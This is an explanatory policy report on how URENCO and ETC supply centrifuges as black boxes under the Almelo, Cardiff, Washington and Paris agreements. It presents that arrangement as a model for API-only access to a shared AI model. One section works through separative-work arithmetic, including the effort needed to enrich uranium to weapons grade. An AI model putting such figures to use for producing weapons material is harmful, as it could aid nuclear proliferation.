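# Black-box centrifuge supply by URENCO and Enrichment Technology Company, and its use as a model for API-only access to a shared AI system

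## What do URENCO and ETC supply, and why is it secret?

URENCO is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations at three plants in Europe and one in the United States. The plants use gas centrifuges designed and made by Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a separate firm owned half by URENCO and half by Orano, the French nuclear fuel company. Orano uses the same technology at its own plant in France. Governments have signed four treaties on who may have this equipment and who may learn how it works. As a rule, a plant's operator may run the centrifuges but may not open, study or copy them, which is why people in the industry call such plants black boxes.

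### How a centrifuge plant works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but behaves the same way chemically. Most reactors need fuel with between 3.5% and 5% uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes can't be separated chemically, all commercial enrichment methods use their difference in weight.

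Uranium arrives at the plant as uranium hexafluoride, a fluorine compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The gas enters a rotor that spins very fast inside a vacuum casing. Heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and lighter ones nearer the axis. The machine produces two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other poorer.

A single centrifuge does little enrichment, so a plant connects thousands of them in a cascade. Each stage of the cascade is a group of centrifuges working in parallel to handle more gas, and successive stages raise the concentration of uranium-235. Each stage passes its richer gas forward and sends its poorer gas back to the previous stage. Enriched uranium leaves at one end of the cascade, and depleted uranium, called tails, leaves at the other.

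Centrifuges have displaced an older method, gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous membranes. According to the European Commission's merger decision on ETC, *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004), diffusion took about 1,400 stages to reach 3–4% enrichment, while a centrifuge cascade might need 10 to 20. Diffusion also used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work, compared with about 50 for centrifuges.

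### Measuring the work: the SWU

URENCO's customers usually deliver their own uranium and pay for the work of enriching it. The industry counts that work, and the capacity of plants, in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, and that the shares of uranium-235 in them are f, p and t. Then:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

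V is the "value function", which is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either isotope. The formula subtracts the value of what went in from the value of what came out. Physicists chose this form of V because it makes the work a centrifuge can do in a year nearly independent of how enriched the gas inside it already is, so a single number can describe a plant's capacity.

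Take 1 kg of reactor uranium at 4.5%, with tails at 0.25% and natural feed at 0.711%. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out again, which fixes the amount of feed:

F = P · (p − t) / (f − t) = 0.0425 / 0.00461 ≈ 9.22 kg

That leaves 8.22 kg of tails. V comes to 2.780 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

SWU = 2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869) ≈ 6.9

The operator can use less uranium by doing more separative work, or the reverse. In the Commission's example, 1 kg at 3% takes 3.8 SWU and 6.0 kg of natural uranium if the tails are 0.25%. Lowering the tails to 0.15% raises the work to 5.0 SWU and cuts the natural uranium to 5.1 kg.

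A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year, by the Commission's 2004 estimate. At 6.9 SWU per kilogram, that is enough to produce roughly 15 to 17 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5% from 135 to 160 tonnes of natural uranium. The estimate looks low for today's American reactors. Their owners bought 15 million SWU in 2024, according to POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. Urenco Deutschland's *Lagebericht und Jahresabschluss*, the 2025 accounts of the German subsidiary, gives the American fleet's capacity as about 97,000 megawatts. That is about 155,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts, though a year's purchases may include uranium for stock.

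URENCO's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, has a capacity of 4.3 million SWU a year, enough to fuel between 28 and 43 large reactors, depending on which of these rates one uses. URENCO puts this capacity at about a third of American demand, which is near the bottom of that range.

### Why the design is secret

The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, which is usually about 90% uranium-235. If the operator feeds enriched uranium through them again, the concentration of uranium-235 keeps rising. Making one kilogram at 90% from natural uranium, with the same 0.25% tails, takes about 208 SWU. An operator could first make 23.6 kg of ordinary 4.5% reactor uranium, which takes 162 SWU, and then enrich that to 90% with another 46 SWU. Nearly four-fifths of the work is therefore done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. At 208 SWU per kilogram, the 100,000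 SWU that fuel one reactor for a year would yield about 480 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

A centrifuge plant far too small to matter commercially can still be militarily important, and it is easier to hide than a diffusion plant because it uses less electricity. For this reason, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), written for the Carnegie Endowment, treats protecting the know-how as central to the governments' duties. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's weapons programme.

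Textbooks explain the physical principle, but governments classify the knowledge of how to build a machine that survives such speeds for years and how to make it in large numbers. In the UK government's published text of the Treaty of Cardiff, which brought France into ETC in 2006, "Centrifuge Technology" therefore covers information, know-how, equipment and components, and extends to the construction of centrifuge factories as well as enrichment plants.

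Secrecy also has a commercial motive. At the spot price of $200 per SWU that URENCO reported for the end of 2025, the yearly capacity of Eunice is worth about $860 million, and a rival without a working design would need a long time to enter that market. According to the Commission's file, USEC, then the American enrichment company, restarted its own centrifuge programme in 1998 and expected full operation in 2008. By mid-2026 its successor, Centrus, had a demonstration cascade of 16 machines at Piketon, Ohio, and expected its first new commercial capacity in 2029, according to POWER. Money and old research evidently could not replace the thirty years of continuous development that the Commission credited to URENCO.

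### The Treaty of Almelo

URENCO is the result of a decision by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to pool their separate work on centrifuges. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. The text, which the UK government presented to Parliament as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), commits the three states to set up joint industrial enterprises that build centrifuges, run enrichment plants and sell enrichment services. Each state, or a company it names, has the right to an equal share in these enterprises.

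In exchange, the states accepted substantial limits on their freedom. Under Article III, none of them may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint enterprises and wait four months for an answer. The enterprises must use their "best endeavours" to meet enrichment orders from customers in the three countries, and must meet them if those customers or their government provide any missing finance.

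Control lies with a Joint Committee, on which each government has one representative and one vote. All its decisions are unanimous. Among other things, the committee decides on:

- any transfer of information from the collaboration to a place outside the three countries, and any licence to use it there;
- any export of equipment or materials;
- the composition of the joint enterprises, and changes to it;
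- the siting of major plants;
- questions of secrecy and of safeguards, meaning the inspections and accounts that verify peaceful use.

The committee can also issue directives that the enterprises must carry out. One government can therefore stop an export, a new foreign plant or a change of ownership. A change of ownership came up in 2013, when all three national shareholdings were for sale. The Dutch government wanted the governments to keep a veto over later share sales and the power to remove directors, but the other sellers feared that these terms would drive buyers away. Hibbs and Rengifo expected an agreement that November. In 2026 the British government and the Netherlands still held a third each, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON held the other third between them (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026).

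In Article VI, the governments undertake that nothing from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons. That category includes any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so it covers West Germany and the Netherlands themselves. The governments also undertake that the joint enterprises will not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, which applies to the British share of the work too, although Britain was already a nuclear power. Article V sets common rules on classification and security.

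After ten years any of the three governments could leave on one year's notice, but the articles on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would stay in force until the governments agreed on replacements. Article IX allows the three to make agreements with other states, and the United States and France came in through such agreements.

### From URENCO to ETC

For three decades URENCO developed, made and ran its own centrifuges. Most enrichers did the same. The one significant exception the Commission knew of in 2004 was China, which had bought centrifuges from Russia.

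URENCO then moved its development and manufacturing business into ETC, including the factories, intellectual property, money and staff, and sold half of ETC to Areva, the French state-controlled group whose fuel business is now Orano. Areva needed to replace its ageing diffusion plant, and URENCO wanted a return on its past investment and more customers for the machines. The two parent companies appoint equal numbers of ETC's directors, and each side's directors can veto the business plan and the budget.

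ETC's work is limited to centrifuge research, design and manufacture. Its parents, URENCO and Orano, buy its machines and compete with each other to sell enrichment. This worried the competition authorities because each parent would have a say over the supplier the other needed in order to expand. The European Commission (2004) approved the deal after guarantees that the two would act independently, above all in deciding on future capacity. Hibbs and Rengifo say that the parents may not give ETC's management commercial data.

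Sources differ on who owns the original know-how. Hibbs and Rengifo write that ETC owns and controls all of it and licenses it to the two enrichers. The UK government's published version of the 2011 Paris Agreement, which covers ETC machines for further American plants, refers in its preamble to a licence from URENCO's side to ETC. Either way, URENCO as an operator now has much the same relationship with ETC as its French competitor does, even though URENCO invented much of the technology.

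### The plants

URENCO had a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*. The table gives the current figures by site. The figures for Almelo and Gronau come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), the Capenhurst figure from a Urenco brochure covering 2021, and those for the two Orano sites from POWER.

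| Plant | Operator | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | URENCO | 5.1 | to about 6.6 by 2030 |
| Capenhurst, England | URENCO | 4.5 | new line for uranium of up to 20%, from 2031 |
| Gronau, Germany | URENCO | 3.4 | to 3.7 in 2026–2027 |
| Eunice, New Mexico | URENCO | 4.3 | 0.7 more by 2027; a further 2.1 between 2032 and 2036 |
| Georges Besse II, Tricastin, France | Orano | 7.5 | 30% expansion under way |
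| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Orano | none yet | 7.4 planned; licence decision due by 30 April 2027 |

Published figures for single sites sometimes differ. The same panel, in *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026), gives 4.9 million SWU for Eunice as of 2023. URENCO's lower figure fits better with the company's total, because it brings the sum of the four sites to 17.3 million SWU.

The plant at Eunice is the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, and its European-designed centrifuges are made in the Netherlands (World Nuclear News, *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*). Six of the eight cascades in its current expansion were in production by October 2026, and URENCO expects to install the last in spring 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project*, 2026). If Orano builds at Oak Ridge, the country's two largest enrichment plants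 will both use centrifuges whose design is owned abroad.

### The comparison with AI

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. With API-only access, users don't have the weights. They send requests to a model on its owner's computers and receive the answers through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. Suppose several states set up a joint project to pay for and use one powerful AI model. They might want every member to benefit from the model while the weights stay in very few hands, since a stolen or copied model, like a centrifuge design, could be used for purposes the members never agreed to. URENCO and ETC have supplied enrichment plants on broadly those terms for years. It is only partly right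 to say, as people often do, that the countries hosting the plants are "barred from the technology". The questions are what the hosts obtained and gave up, whether the secret held, and whether the arrangement would work for an AI model that members may query but never hold.

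## What did France obtain when it joined ETC?

Areva (now Orano) obtained half the shares in ETC, a licence to use its centrifuges, and a right to buy as many as its own plants needed. The French government obtained an equal vote on who else may have the technology. Joining alone did not give either of them the design. Part of this is set out in contracts that Areva and URENCO signed on 24 November 2003. The rest is in the Treaty of Cardiff, which Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France signed on 12 July 2005 and which appears in English in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

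### Why France needed the centrifuge

Areva had a single enrichment plant, Georges Besse at Tricastin on the Rhône, which had run on gaseous diffusion since 1979. Its builders expected it to last 25 years, and maintenance had added about ten. According to the French Senate's report on the treaty, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Pintat, 2005), the plant could hardly run past 2015. Electricity made up about 60% of its costs. Three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station supplied only this plant, which used about 5% of France's nuclear electricity.

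Switching to centrifuges would save nearly all of this electricity. At the European Commission's rates of electricity use for the two methods, the old plant needed a constant load of about 2,600 megawatts to deliver roughly 9 million SWU in 2002. Its planned replacement, Georges Besse II, would need about 43 megawatts to produce 7.5 million SWU a year.

A new diffusion plant would have required no research, but Areva would have kept paying diffusion's electricity costs. Another option was Silva, a laser process developed by the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state research body that owned most of Areva. Areva's fuel subsidiary Cogema shared the cost from 1993 to 2002. In July 2000 a panel of independent experts concluded that Silva would not be competitive by the time the old plant had to close.

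That left centrifuges, a technology that, in Pintat's words, France had never had. The Commission found that the CEA had worked on centrifuges until 1978 and then concentrated on lasers until 2003. Areva and URENCO told the Commission that a fresh start would take 10 to 15 years, so a French machine would have been ready between 2014 and 2019. The Commission found it hard to judge whether that was too late, because Areva had said publicly that the old diffusion plant could run into the early 2020s. But it considered a new French design extremely unlikely to match URENCO's, and it expected rising power prices to make diffusion steadily less competitive in the meantime.

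Areva had also talked to JNFL, the Japanese enrichment company, but chose URENCO as the quickest and least risky route. Guy Lengagne, a member of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, said the deal showed that France had been overtaken, and asked why French research had not produced the technology itself. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, the committee's rapporteur, Remiller (2005), traced the problem to the 1960s, when France was ahead in diffusion and saw no use in joining the countries that went on to sign the Treaty of Almelo. He thought that if Areva had not made a deal, URENCO would very probably have gone to USEC, Areva's American competitor.

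The French parliament did not learn the price of the shares, though Areva's accounts showed a deposit of €150 million in 2003. Areva also buys the machines, which accounted for more than half of the roughly €3 billion it expected to spend on Georges Besse II over ten years. In addition, it pays ETC a royalty based on the capacity of the centrifuges delivered.

### Machines, research and the return of know-how

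Article II of the treaty entitles Areva and URENCO each to as many centrifuges from ETC as they certify they need for their own enrichment. The governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries, so ETC may not favor URENCO, which created it, over Areva.

The same article restricts research, on the model of the Treaty of Almelo. The restriction binds all four governments as well as Areva and URENCO, and it works like this:

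1. Any of them that wants to develop centrifuge technology for commercial use must first offer the project to ETC.
2. If ETC accepts, the work takes place inside ETC.
3. If ETC declines, the project may go ahead elsewhere.
4. Before using the results, however, the government or company must offer them to ETC on fair and reasonable terms, and may use them only if ETC has not accepted within four months.

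This is closer to a right of first refusal than to the ban on rival research it is often called. Areva could legally develop an independent French centrifuge, but it would have to present the project to ETC, which is half owned by Areva's main European competitor, at both the beginning and the end. ETC could exercise its right each time.

France gave up very little by accepting this restriction in 2005, since the CEA had abandoned centrifuges 27 years earlier. The restriction covers only gas centrifuges and associated technology, so France remained free to work on lasers, and Pintat reports that France kept the results of Silva for possible future use. The restriction also does not cover research with no commercial purpose.

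Article II commits the governments to help, where necessary, to pass to ETC any centrifuge technology developed at a plant using its machines. If engineers at Tricastin improved the centrifuges, the French government would have to help ETC get the improvement if necessary, and URENCO could then benefit as ETC's other customer. The same applies in reverse to an improvement made at a URENCO plant. Annex I gives ETC sole ownership of the patents and know-how from its own research, and no government may challenge them.

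### The French vote

Article III creates the Quadripartite Committee, which supervises ETC under much the same rules that the Joint Committee applies to URENCO. Each government has one vote, decisions must be unanimous, and the company must carry out the committee's directives. France therefore votes on security classification, on any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, and on licences to use it there. ETC also needs the committee's approval for changes to its constitution or control, and for the sites of its factories.

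The votes do not depend on shareholding. Areva's purchase cut the Dutch state's indirect stake in ETC from 33.3% to 16.7%, but the Dutch government assured the lower house in written answers that it would always keep its veto (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2006). France obtained the same veto when it joined, over technology that the other three countries had spent more than thirty years developing.

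France had a chance to use this power in 2011, when ETC's owners wanted to send classified data to the American nuclear regulator for licensing further plants in the United States. According to a Dutch government note from that year, copied on berthub.eu, this required the unanimous consent of the Quadripartite Committee, which could give it only once a treaty between the four countries and the United States was in force. France therefore had to agree before the data could be sent.

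The unanimity rule lets France prevent a transfer to another country, but France can't use it to make its partners approve something it wants. France's legal remedies are also weak. Article XII provides for binding arbitration if the committee and direct negotiation fail to settle a dispute, but any other government can block the arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

France can't leave quickly either. The treaty runs for 30 years from 1 July 2006 and then renews automatically for ten years at a time. A government can withdraw on its own only at the end of a term, with at least a year's notice, so France's first opportunity comes in mid-2036. If France withdrew, the obligations on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would continue until the governments replaced them, as under the Treaty of Almelo. The research restriction is not among the articles that continue, so France could again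 develop a commercial centrifuge, though it would still have to protect ETC's secrets.

### Who may see the design

Article VII(2) comes closest to barring France from the technology. It requires each government to ensure that ETC's present and future shareholders, direct or indirect, do not get access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". Classified information includes whatever a person could learn from the equipment itself, so owning half of ETC doesn't entitle Areva to open one of the company's centrifuges.

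The clause rules out shares as a ground for access but leaves the other grounds, set out in Annex II, in place. For anything graded confidential or above, a person needs clearance from the relevant national agency and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. The person must also be a national of one of the four countries, unless the Quadripartite Committee agrees to an exception. On paper, a French engineer is therefore in the same position as a Dutch or German one.

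France also clears its own nationals to work on the project. Article VIII requires each government to name a national agency to protect the information, and France chose the office of the senior defence official at its economy ministry. According to Remiller, the office's tasks include granting these clearances, controlling classified contracts and opening an investigation if information leaks. It also sits on the sub-committee for classification and security.

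Public bodies held about 93% of Areva in 2005, which made the French state an indirect shareholder in ETC with no claim on its secrets. As a party to the treaty, the state also votes on how to protect those secrets and decides which French citizens are fit to see them.

But clearance is little use to an engineer whose job doesn't require the information, and most of the jobs that do are outside France. When the deal closed in July 2006, ETC had sites at Almelo, Capenhurst, Gronau and Jülich, none of them in France, according to a company announcement reprinted by the French news site Enerzine. A French factory would need the Quadripartite Committee's unanimous approval.

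Official documents differ on what Areva would learn as the operator of a plant. The French government's bill to approve the treaty, *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord* (Assemblée nationale, 2005), refers to Areva negotiating the acquisition of the technology. Pintat, more carefully, writes that Areva would have access to the technology without becoming its holder, and that its contract was a licence to use it and "non pas d'un transfert de technologie" (not a transfer of technology). But in the next sentence he reports that ETC would give Areva's enrichment subsidiary all the information, processes and know-how needed to design, build and run the new plant.

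The Dutch government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, sound more restrictive. They said that ETC applied a "black box" principle, under which only the centrifuges would go to France and the technological know-how would stay with ETC in Almelo. Areva's operating company would receive only the operational information needed to run the plant safely and reliably. The government added that the same principle applied to URENCO's own plants.

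These accounts are compatible if the know-how in Pintat's report concerns the plant rather than the centrifuge. An operator has to know how to house the cascades, supply them with gas and power and keep them within their limits, but not how to make a rotor. This seems the most likely reading, but neither document reproduces the licence, so it isn't certain exactly which know-how ETC shares. Hibbs and Rengifo likewise describe the rule as denying shareholders any classified information beyond what is needed to operate a plant safely. Article VII contains no such exception, but it deals only with access through shares, so it doesn't prevent ETC from giving an operator the information it needs.

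### The limit on weapons uranium

Article IV(1) repeats the Almelo undertaking not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get nuclear weapons, and binds all four governments. Article IV(2) applies to France alone and requires its government to ensure that nobody who builds or runs an ETC-equipped plant on French territory produces weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

France gave the same undertaking that the other three countries had given at Almelo, as Bot (2005) points out in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister's letter presenting the treaty to parliament. According to the explanatory note with the letter, the general aim was to oblige France to adopt the policies on weapons and secrecy that the three had already developed. France would apply the Almelo security rules from the first day, and any later four-country policy could not be laxer.

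A side letter signed with the treaty went further than Article IV(2) and limited French plants to producing low-enriched uranium, usually defined as less than 20% uranium-235. France gave up little by agreeing to this, because it had already stopped making material for weapons and had closed its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. The safeguards were a more notable concession. As a nuclear-weapon state, France did not automatically have to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to its civil plants, but Article V places every French plant that uses ETC's technology under the agency's safeguards.

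### The competition decision of 2004

Before the governments could sign, the companies needed approval under European competition law. Their deal was too small to fall under the Commission's merger rules automatically, but in April 2004 France, Sweden and Germany asked the Commission to examine it. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in June, citing serious doubts, and approved the deal on 6 October subject to conditions.

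Areva and URENCO together supplied most of the enrichment that European utilities bought, 75–80% according to Pintat. There were only 13 customers and between 10 and 20 contracts a year. The Commission reasoned that in such a small market, two suppliers could share out the customers without an agreement, by bidding unattractively for contracts that "belonged" to the other. It thought ETC would make this easier in two ways. ETC's board had to vote unanimously to supply centrifuges to either owner, so each owner could veto the other's expansion. Both owners also appointed directors, so each would find out how many machines the other was ordering.

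The companies had proposed confidentiality rules, but the Commission thought them inadequate. ETC's directors would still be paid by the company that had appointed them, and some might also sit on its board. The Commission found it "inconceivable" that they could forget at one company what they had learned at the other.

The companies then agreed to stronger terms, which apply for as long as the joint venture exists. ETC's executives now decide on new supply contracts with Areva or URENCO, even those outside the business plan, and must consider only ETC's interests. The main exception is that the other side's directors can still reject a contract that would require ETC to invest more than a set amount in its own factories. The published decision gives this amount only as less than €20 million. The Commission expected any ordinary expansion of an existing plant to fall within the limit, and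 thought ETC would have enough spare capacity once the first big projects were complete.

A second set of terms creates what the Commission calls firewalls:

- ETC's executives may not have contracts with either owner or pass commercially sensitive information to them.
- Directors may not have commercial responsibility for enrichment at the company that appointed them, though they may have technical responsibility for running its plants.
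- Directors may see sensitive information only for certain board duties, may not pass it on, and must return or destroy it when they leave.
- ETC must keep its plants separate from those of its owners, and must be able to dismiss staff at once for a breach of confidentiality.

ETC's auditors check compliance every year and the Commission receives their reports. As a further safeguard, both companies send the terms of their enrichment contracts, including prices, to the Euratom Supply Agency, the EU body that oversees the supply of nuclear material. If prices looked wrong, the agency could allow more Russian uranium imports.

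These barriers stop Areva and URENCO from learning about each other's business through ETC, whereas the treaty's secrecy rules stop both of them from learning how the centrifuge works. The Commission's definition of commercially sensitive information covers matters such as prices, customers, costs and capacity. ETC and its owners may still exchange such information for project management and technical support, since ETC needs to know a plant's size and timetable to equip it. The rule on directors is mainly aimed at people in sales and marketing. Enerzine's copy of the 2006 announcement names URENCO's finance director, Bart Le Blanc, as ETC's new chairman, but does not make clear whether he gave up his old post.

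The Commission removed the companies' veto over each other's ordinary expansion but left the governments' veto in place, which it considered necessary to prevent the spread of enrichment technology. Any new supply contract that the executives approve still needs the consent of the Joint Committee or the Quadripartite Committee. Areva's entitlement to machines under Article II is therefore a strong claim against ETC and URENCO, but it gives Areva much less protection if a government refuses consent.

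### Why Dutch approval took longest

The French parliament was in a hurry because the contracts between Areva and URENCO would lapse if the treaty was not in force by 31 December 2005. The government introduced its bill on 5 October. The National Assembly adopted it on 21 October, and the Senate's foreign affairs committee approved it five days later.

The Dutch government also wanted the treaty approved quickly. On 18 October it asked for tacit approval, under which a treaty goes through unless enough members object by a deadline. The threshold was 30 members of the lower house, and the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* records that 37 demanded a full bill on 10 November. Written questions followed on 29 December, two days before the contracts were due to lapse. The companies evidently let the date pass.

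Most of the questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2005) were about the spread of nuclear weapons. Socialist Party members argued that the treaty had a fundamental weakness because it again relied on "need to know", the principle that had failed when A. Q. Khan acquired centrifuge knowledge at Almelo. They also accused the European governments of a double standard, since Britain, France and Germany were then pressing Iran to give up enrichment while sharing the technology among themselves. Labour members objected to the possible use of the uranium in French submarines.

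On Khan, the government replied that the Almelo rules would have been sufficient if people had followed them. It said it had since tightened supervision, and that URENCO had divided up the knowledge further in 2003 by separating its technology business from its enrichment plants. This does not really answer the objection that the system depended on people following the rules. Members also couldn't judge the improvements, because the government said the measures were secret. On Iran, the government argued that Iran had hidden its nuclear activities for two decades and had to restore confidence. It said that the treaty did not deal with submarine fuel, but that the licence for Georges Besse II allowed enrichment only up to 6%, too low for naval reactors.

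Hibbs and Rengifo write that Dutch ratification took two years of parliamentary debate. In the official papers, the process took about seven months, from the request for tacit approval to the approval act of 29 May 2006 (Staatsblad, *Wet van 29 mei 2006*, 2006). The longer figure makes sense only if the count starts near November 2003, when ministers first told parliament about the deal. Little resistance remained by the end, and the upper house's foreign affairs committee had no comments (Eerste Kamer, *Eindverslag van de vaste commissie voor Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2006). The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2006, and Areva took its half of ETC two days later.

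## What did the United States accept in order to host the plants?

The United States agreed to use European centrifuges, and the information that comes with them, only to build and run particular enrichment plants. It may not pass them to outside countries, and it must protect them for as long as any remain under its control. Unlike France, it received no vote on who else may have the technology. But its nuclear regulator may receive classified information about the machines, and American law governs what happens in the plants. That law treats operating data from a European centrifuge as an American secret, so the centrifuge's designers may see it only after screening.

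### Three agreements

The first agreement dealt only with information. URENCO wanted to build a plant with American partners and needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civil nuclear sites. To apply, it had to send classified information to the United States, and it needed permission from the three Almelo governments to do so. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments* (1990) allowed URENCO to give a joint venture with American companies any classified and commercially confidential information needed to obtain the licences or otherwise prepare to build and run the plant. The agreement lasted one year, during which the governments hoped to negotiate a fuller one.

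The governments needed more time, so six days before the year ran out they exchanged notes to extend the first agreement until the fuller one replaced it. The notes appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Three Governments* (1993). The formalities for the extension took until 7 July 1992, and the governments signed the fuller agreement in Washington on 24 July.

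The Washington Agreement covers a single plant. Its text, as printed in the German law approving it (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994), does not specify a site. The joint venture, Louisiana Energy Services, took its name from the state where it first planned to build, but the plant opened at Eunice, New Mexico, in June 2010. According to the NRC, the American partners Exelon, Duke Power and Entergy left the venture after it received its licence, so URENCO now owns all of it.

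By then Areva also wanted an American plant, in Idaho. It would use machines from ETC, over which France had a vote, so the Washington Agreement did not cover it. The five governments signed the Paris Agreement to cover any further American plant that uses ETC's centrifuges and belongs to URENCO or Areva.

| | 1990 agreement | Washington Agreement | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 11 April 1990 | 24 July 1992 | 24 February 2011 |
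| In force | 11 April 1990 | 1 February 1995 | 31 January 2012 |
| European parties | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands |
| Covers | Information for licensing and preparation | URENCO's plant at Eunice | Any further plant with ETC's centrifuges |
| Term | One year, then until the Washington Agreement took over | 30 years, then one extension of 15 | 30 years, then 15 at a time |

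Eunice stayed under the 1992 agreement because URENCO asked for this. According to the Dutch government's *Toelichtende Nota*, the explanatory note that went to parliament with the Paris Agreement, URENCO argued that a change would cause legal uncertainty and large financial losses. The exclusion from the Paris Agreement covers the whole Eunice plant, so its current expansion should also fall under the 1992 terms. The first 30 years of those terms ended in early 2025. The Dutch treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the three Governments*) records no termination, so the single 15-year extension that the agreement provides for has presumably begun and would end in early 2040.

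The same note explains why the United States might accept foreign conditions. In 2011 it imported more than 90% of the enrichment it needed. Nearly half of the imports came from Russia, which was converting surplus weapons material under a contract due to end in 2013. USEC, the American enricher, still used gaseous diffusion and had serious technical and financial trouble with the centrifuge meant to replace that process.

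### Limits on use

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) gives the full text of the Paris Agreement. Under Article II, the European governments provide for the technology's transfer to the United States, and its use there, "to establish, construct and operate" the plants. These purposes do not include manufacturing centrifuges. The Dutch government calls this the same "black box" arrangement as in France. ETC's technicians supervise the installation, and Areva receives only a licence to use the machines.

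Article XI prohibits the American government from using anything transferred under the agreement "for any purpose, including but not limited to commercial purposes", apart from those agreed, unless all four European governments consent in writing. The Dutch government reads this as covering every possible use, including publication, and adds that the United States may not use ETC's data for its own enrichment activities. This mattered in practice in 2011 because the American centrifuge project could have benefited from information about a design that already worked.

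The 1990 agreement had a weaker version of this bar. URENCO's joint venture first had to ask the NRC to recognise information as commercially confidential, and until the NRC decided, the American government only had to use its "best efforts" to treat it as confidential. The Washington Agreement extended the bar to all transferred information, and the Paris Agreement kept the wording almost unchanged. Article XI binds the American government, while private companies and individuals are subject to American law on trade secrets and classified information.

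The technology may also leave the United States only by certain routes. The Washington Agreement allows it to go to any of the parties. Under Article VI of the Paris Agreement it depends on where the technology came from:

- Technology that came from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may go to any of those three.
- Technology that came from France may go only to France.

A failed centrifuge from a future plant in Tennessee could therefore return to ETC at Almelo, where it was made, but as the article is worded, the plant could not send it to Orano's engineers at Tricastin in France.

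The technology, the plants and the enriched uranium they produce may be used only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". American officials and others have disputed what that phrase covers. If the United States exports the uranium, the receiving government must give equivalent assurances. The United States also had to put the plants on its list of sites open to IAEA inspection. Like France, it had no general duty to admit the agency's inspectors, but it has voluntarily accepted safeguards on civil sites since 1980.

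### Duties that outlive the agreement

The first term of the Paris Agreement runs until the end of January 2042. The United States, France, or the other three European governments acting together can prevent an extension by giving at least a year's notice. France has its own right to leave because, according to the Dutch government, its constitution didn't allow it to depend on its partners for that decision. If a European party gives notice, the others can agree in writing to continue without it.

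Leaving the agreement would free the United States from few of its obligations. Under Article XIV, the articles on peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection, transfers, secrecy and commercial information stay in force as long as any technology, material, equipment or components they cover remain in the United States, or under its control anywhere. They can end earlier only if all five governments agree that the items are no longer usable for nuclear activity relevant to safeguards.

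Article II, which contains the European commitment to let the technology into the country and the American commitment to let the Europeans see data from the plants, is not among the surviving articles. If the United States left in 2042, it would lose its claim to new technology under the agreement but remain bound by nearly every restriction on what it already had. Returning the centrifuges might not end these duties, because "material" includes uranium from the plant, which could stay in the country for much longer.

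### What the American regulator may see

Classified information from Europe goes to the NRC first, not directly to the plant's operator, unless the governments agree otherwise. It travels by diplomatic bag or, under the Paris Agreement, by approved encrypted means. It arrives with a European security grading, and the NRC then gives it an American classification and must protect it at least as well as the Europeans do.

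Both sides therefore classify the same information, and the European grading sets the minimum level of protection. The NRC may add to that protection, but under the Paris Agreement it may not go below the European level without the consent of the Quadripartite Agency, through which the security offices of the four countries act in turn. This rule has applied since 1990, with slight changes in wording.

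Anyone who wants access needs clearance from their own country at "Confidential" or above, and approval from either the NRC or the Quadripartite Agency. Because Article IX requires only one of these approvals, the NRC can approve a cleared American without asking the Europeans. The European governments must also supply the information and help that American authorities need to meet US legal requirements. The 1990 agreement also allowed people outside government to see classified documents during licensing, subject to protective rules.

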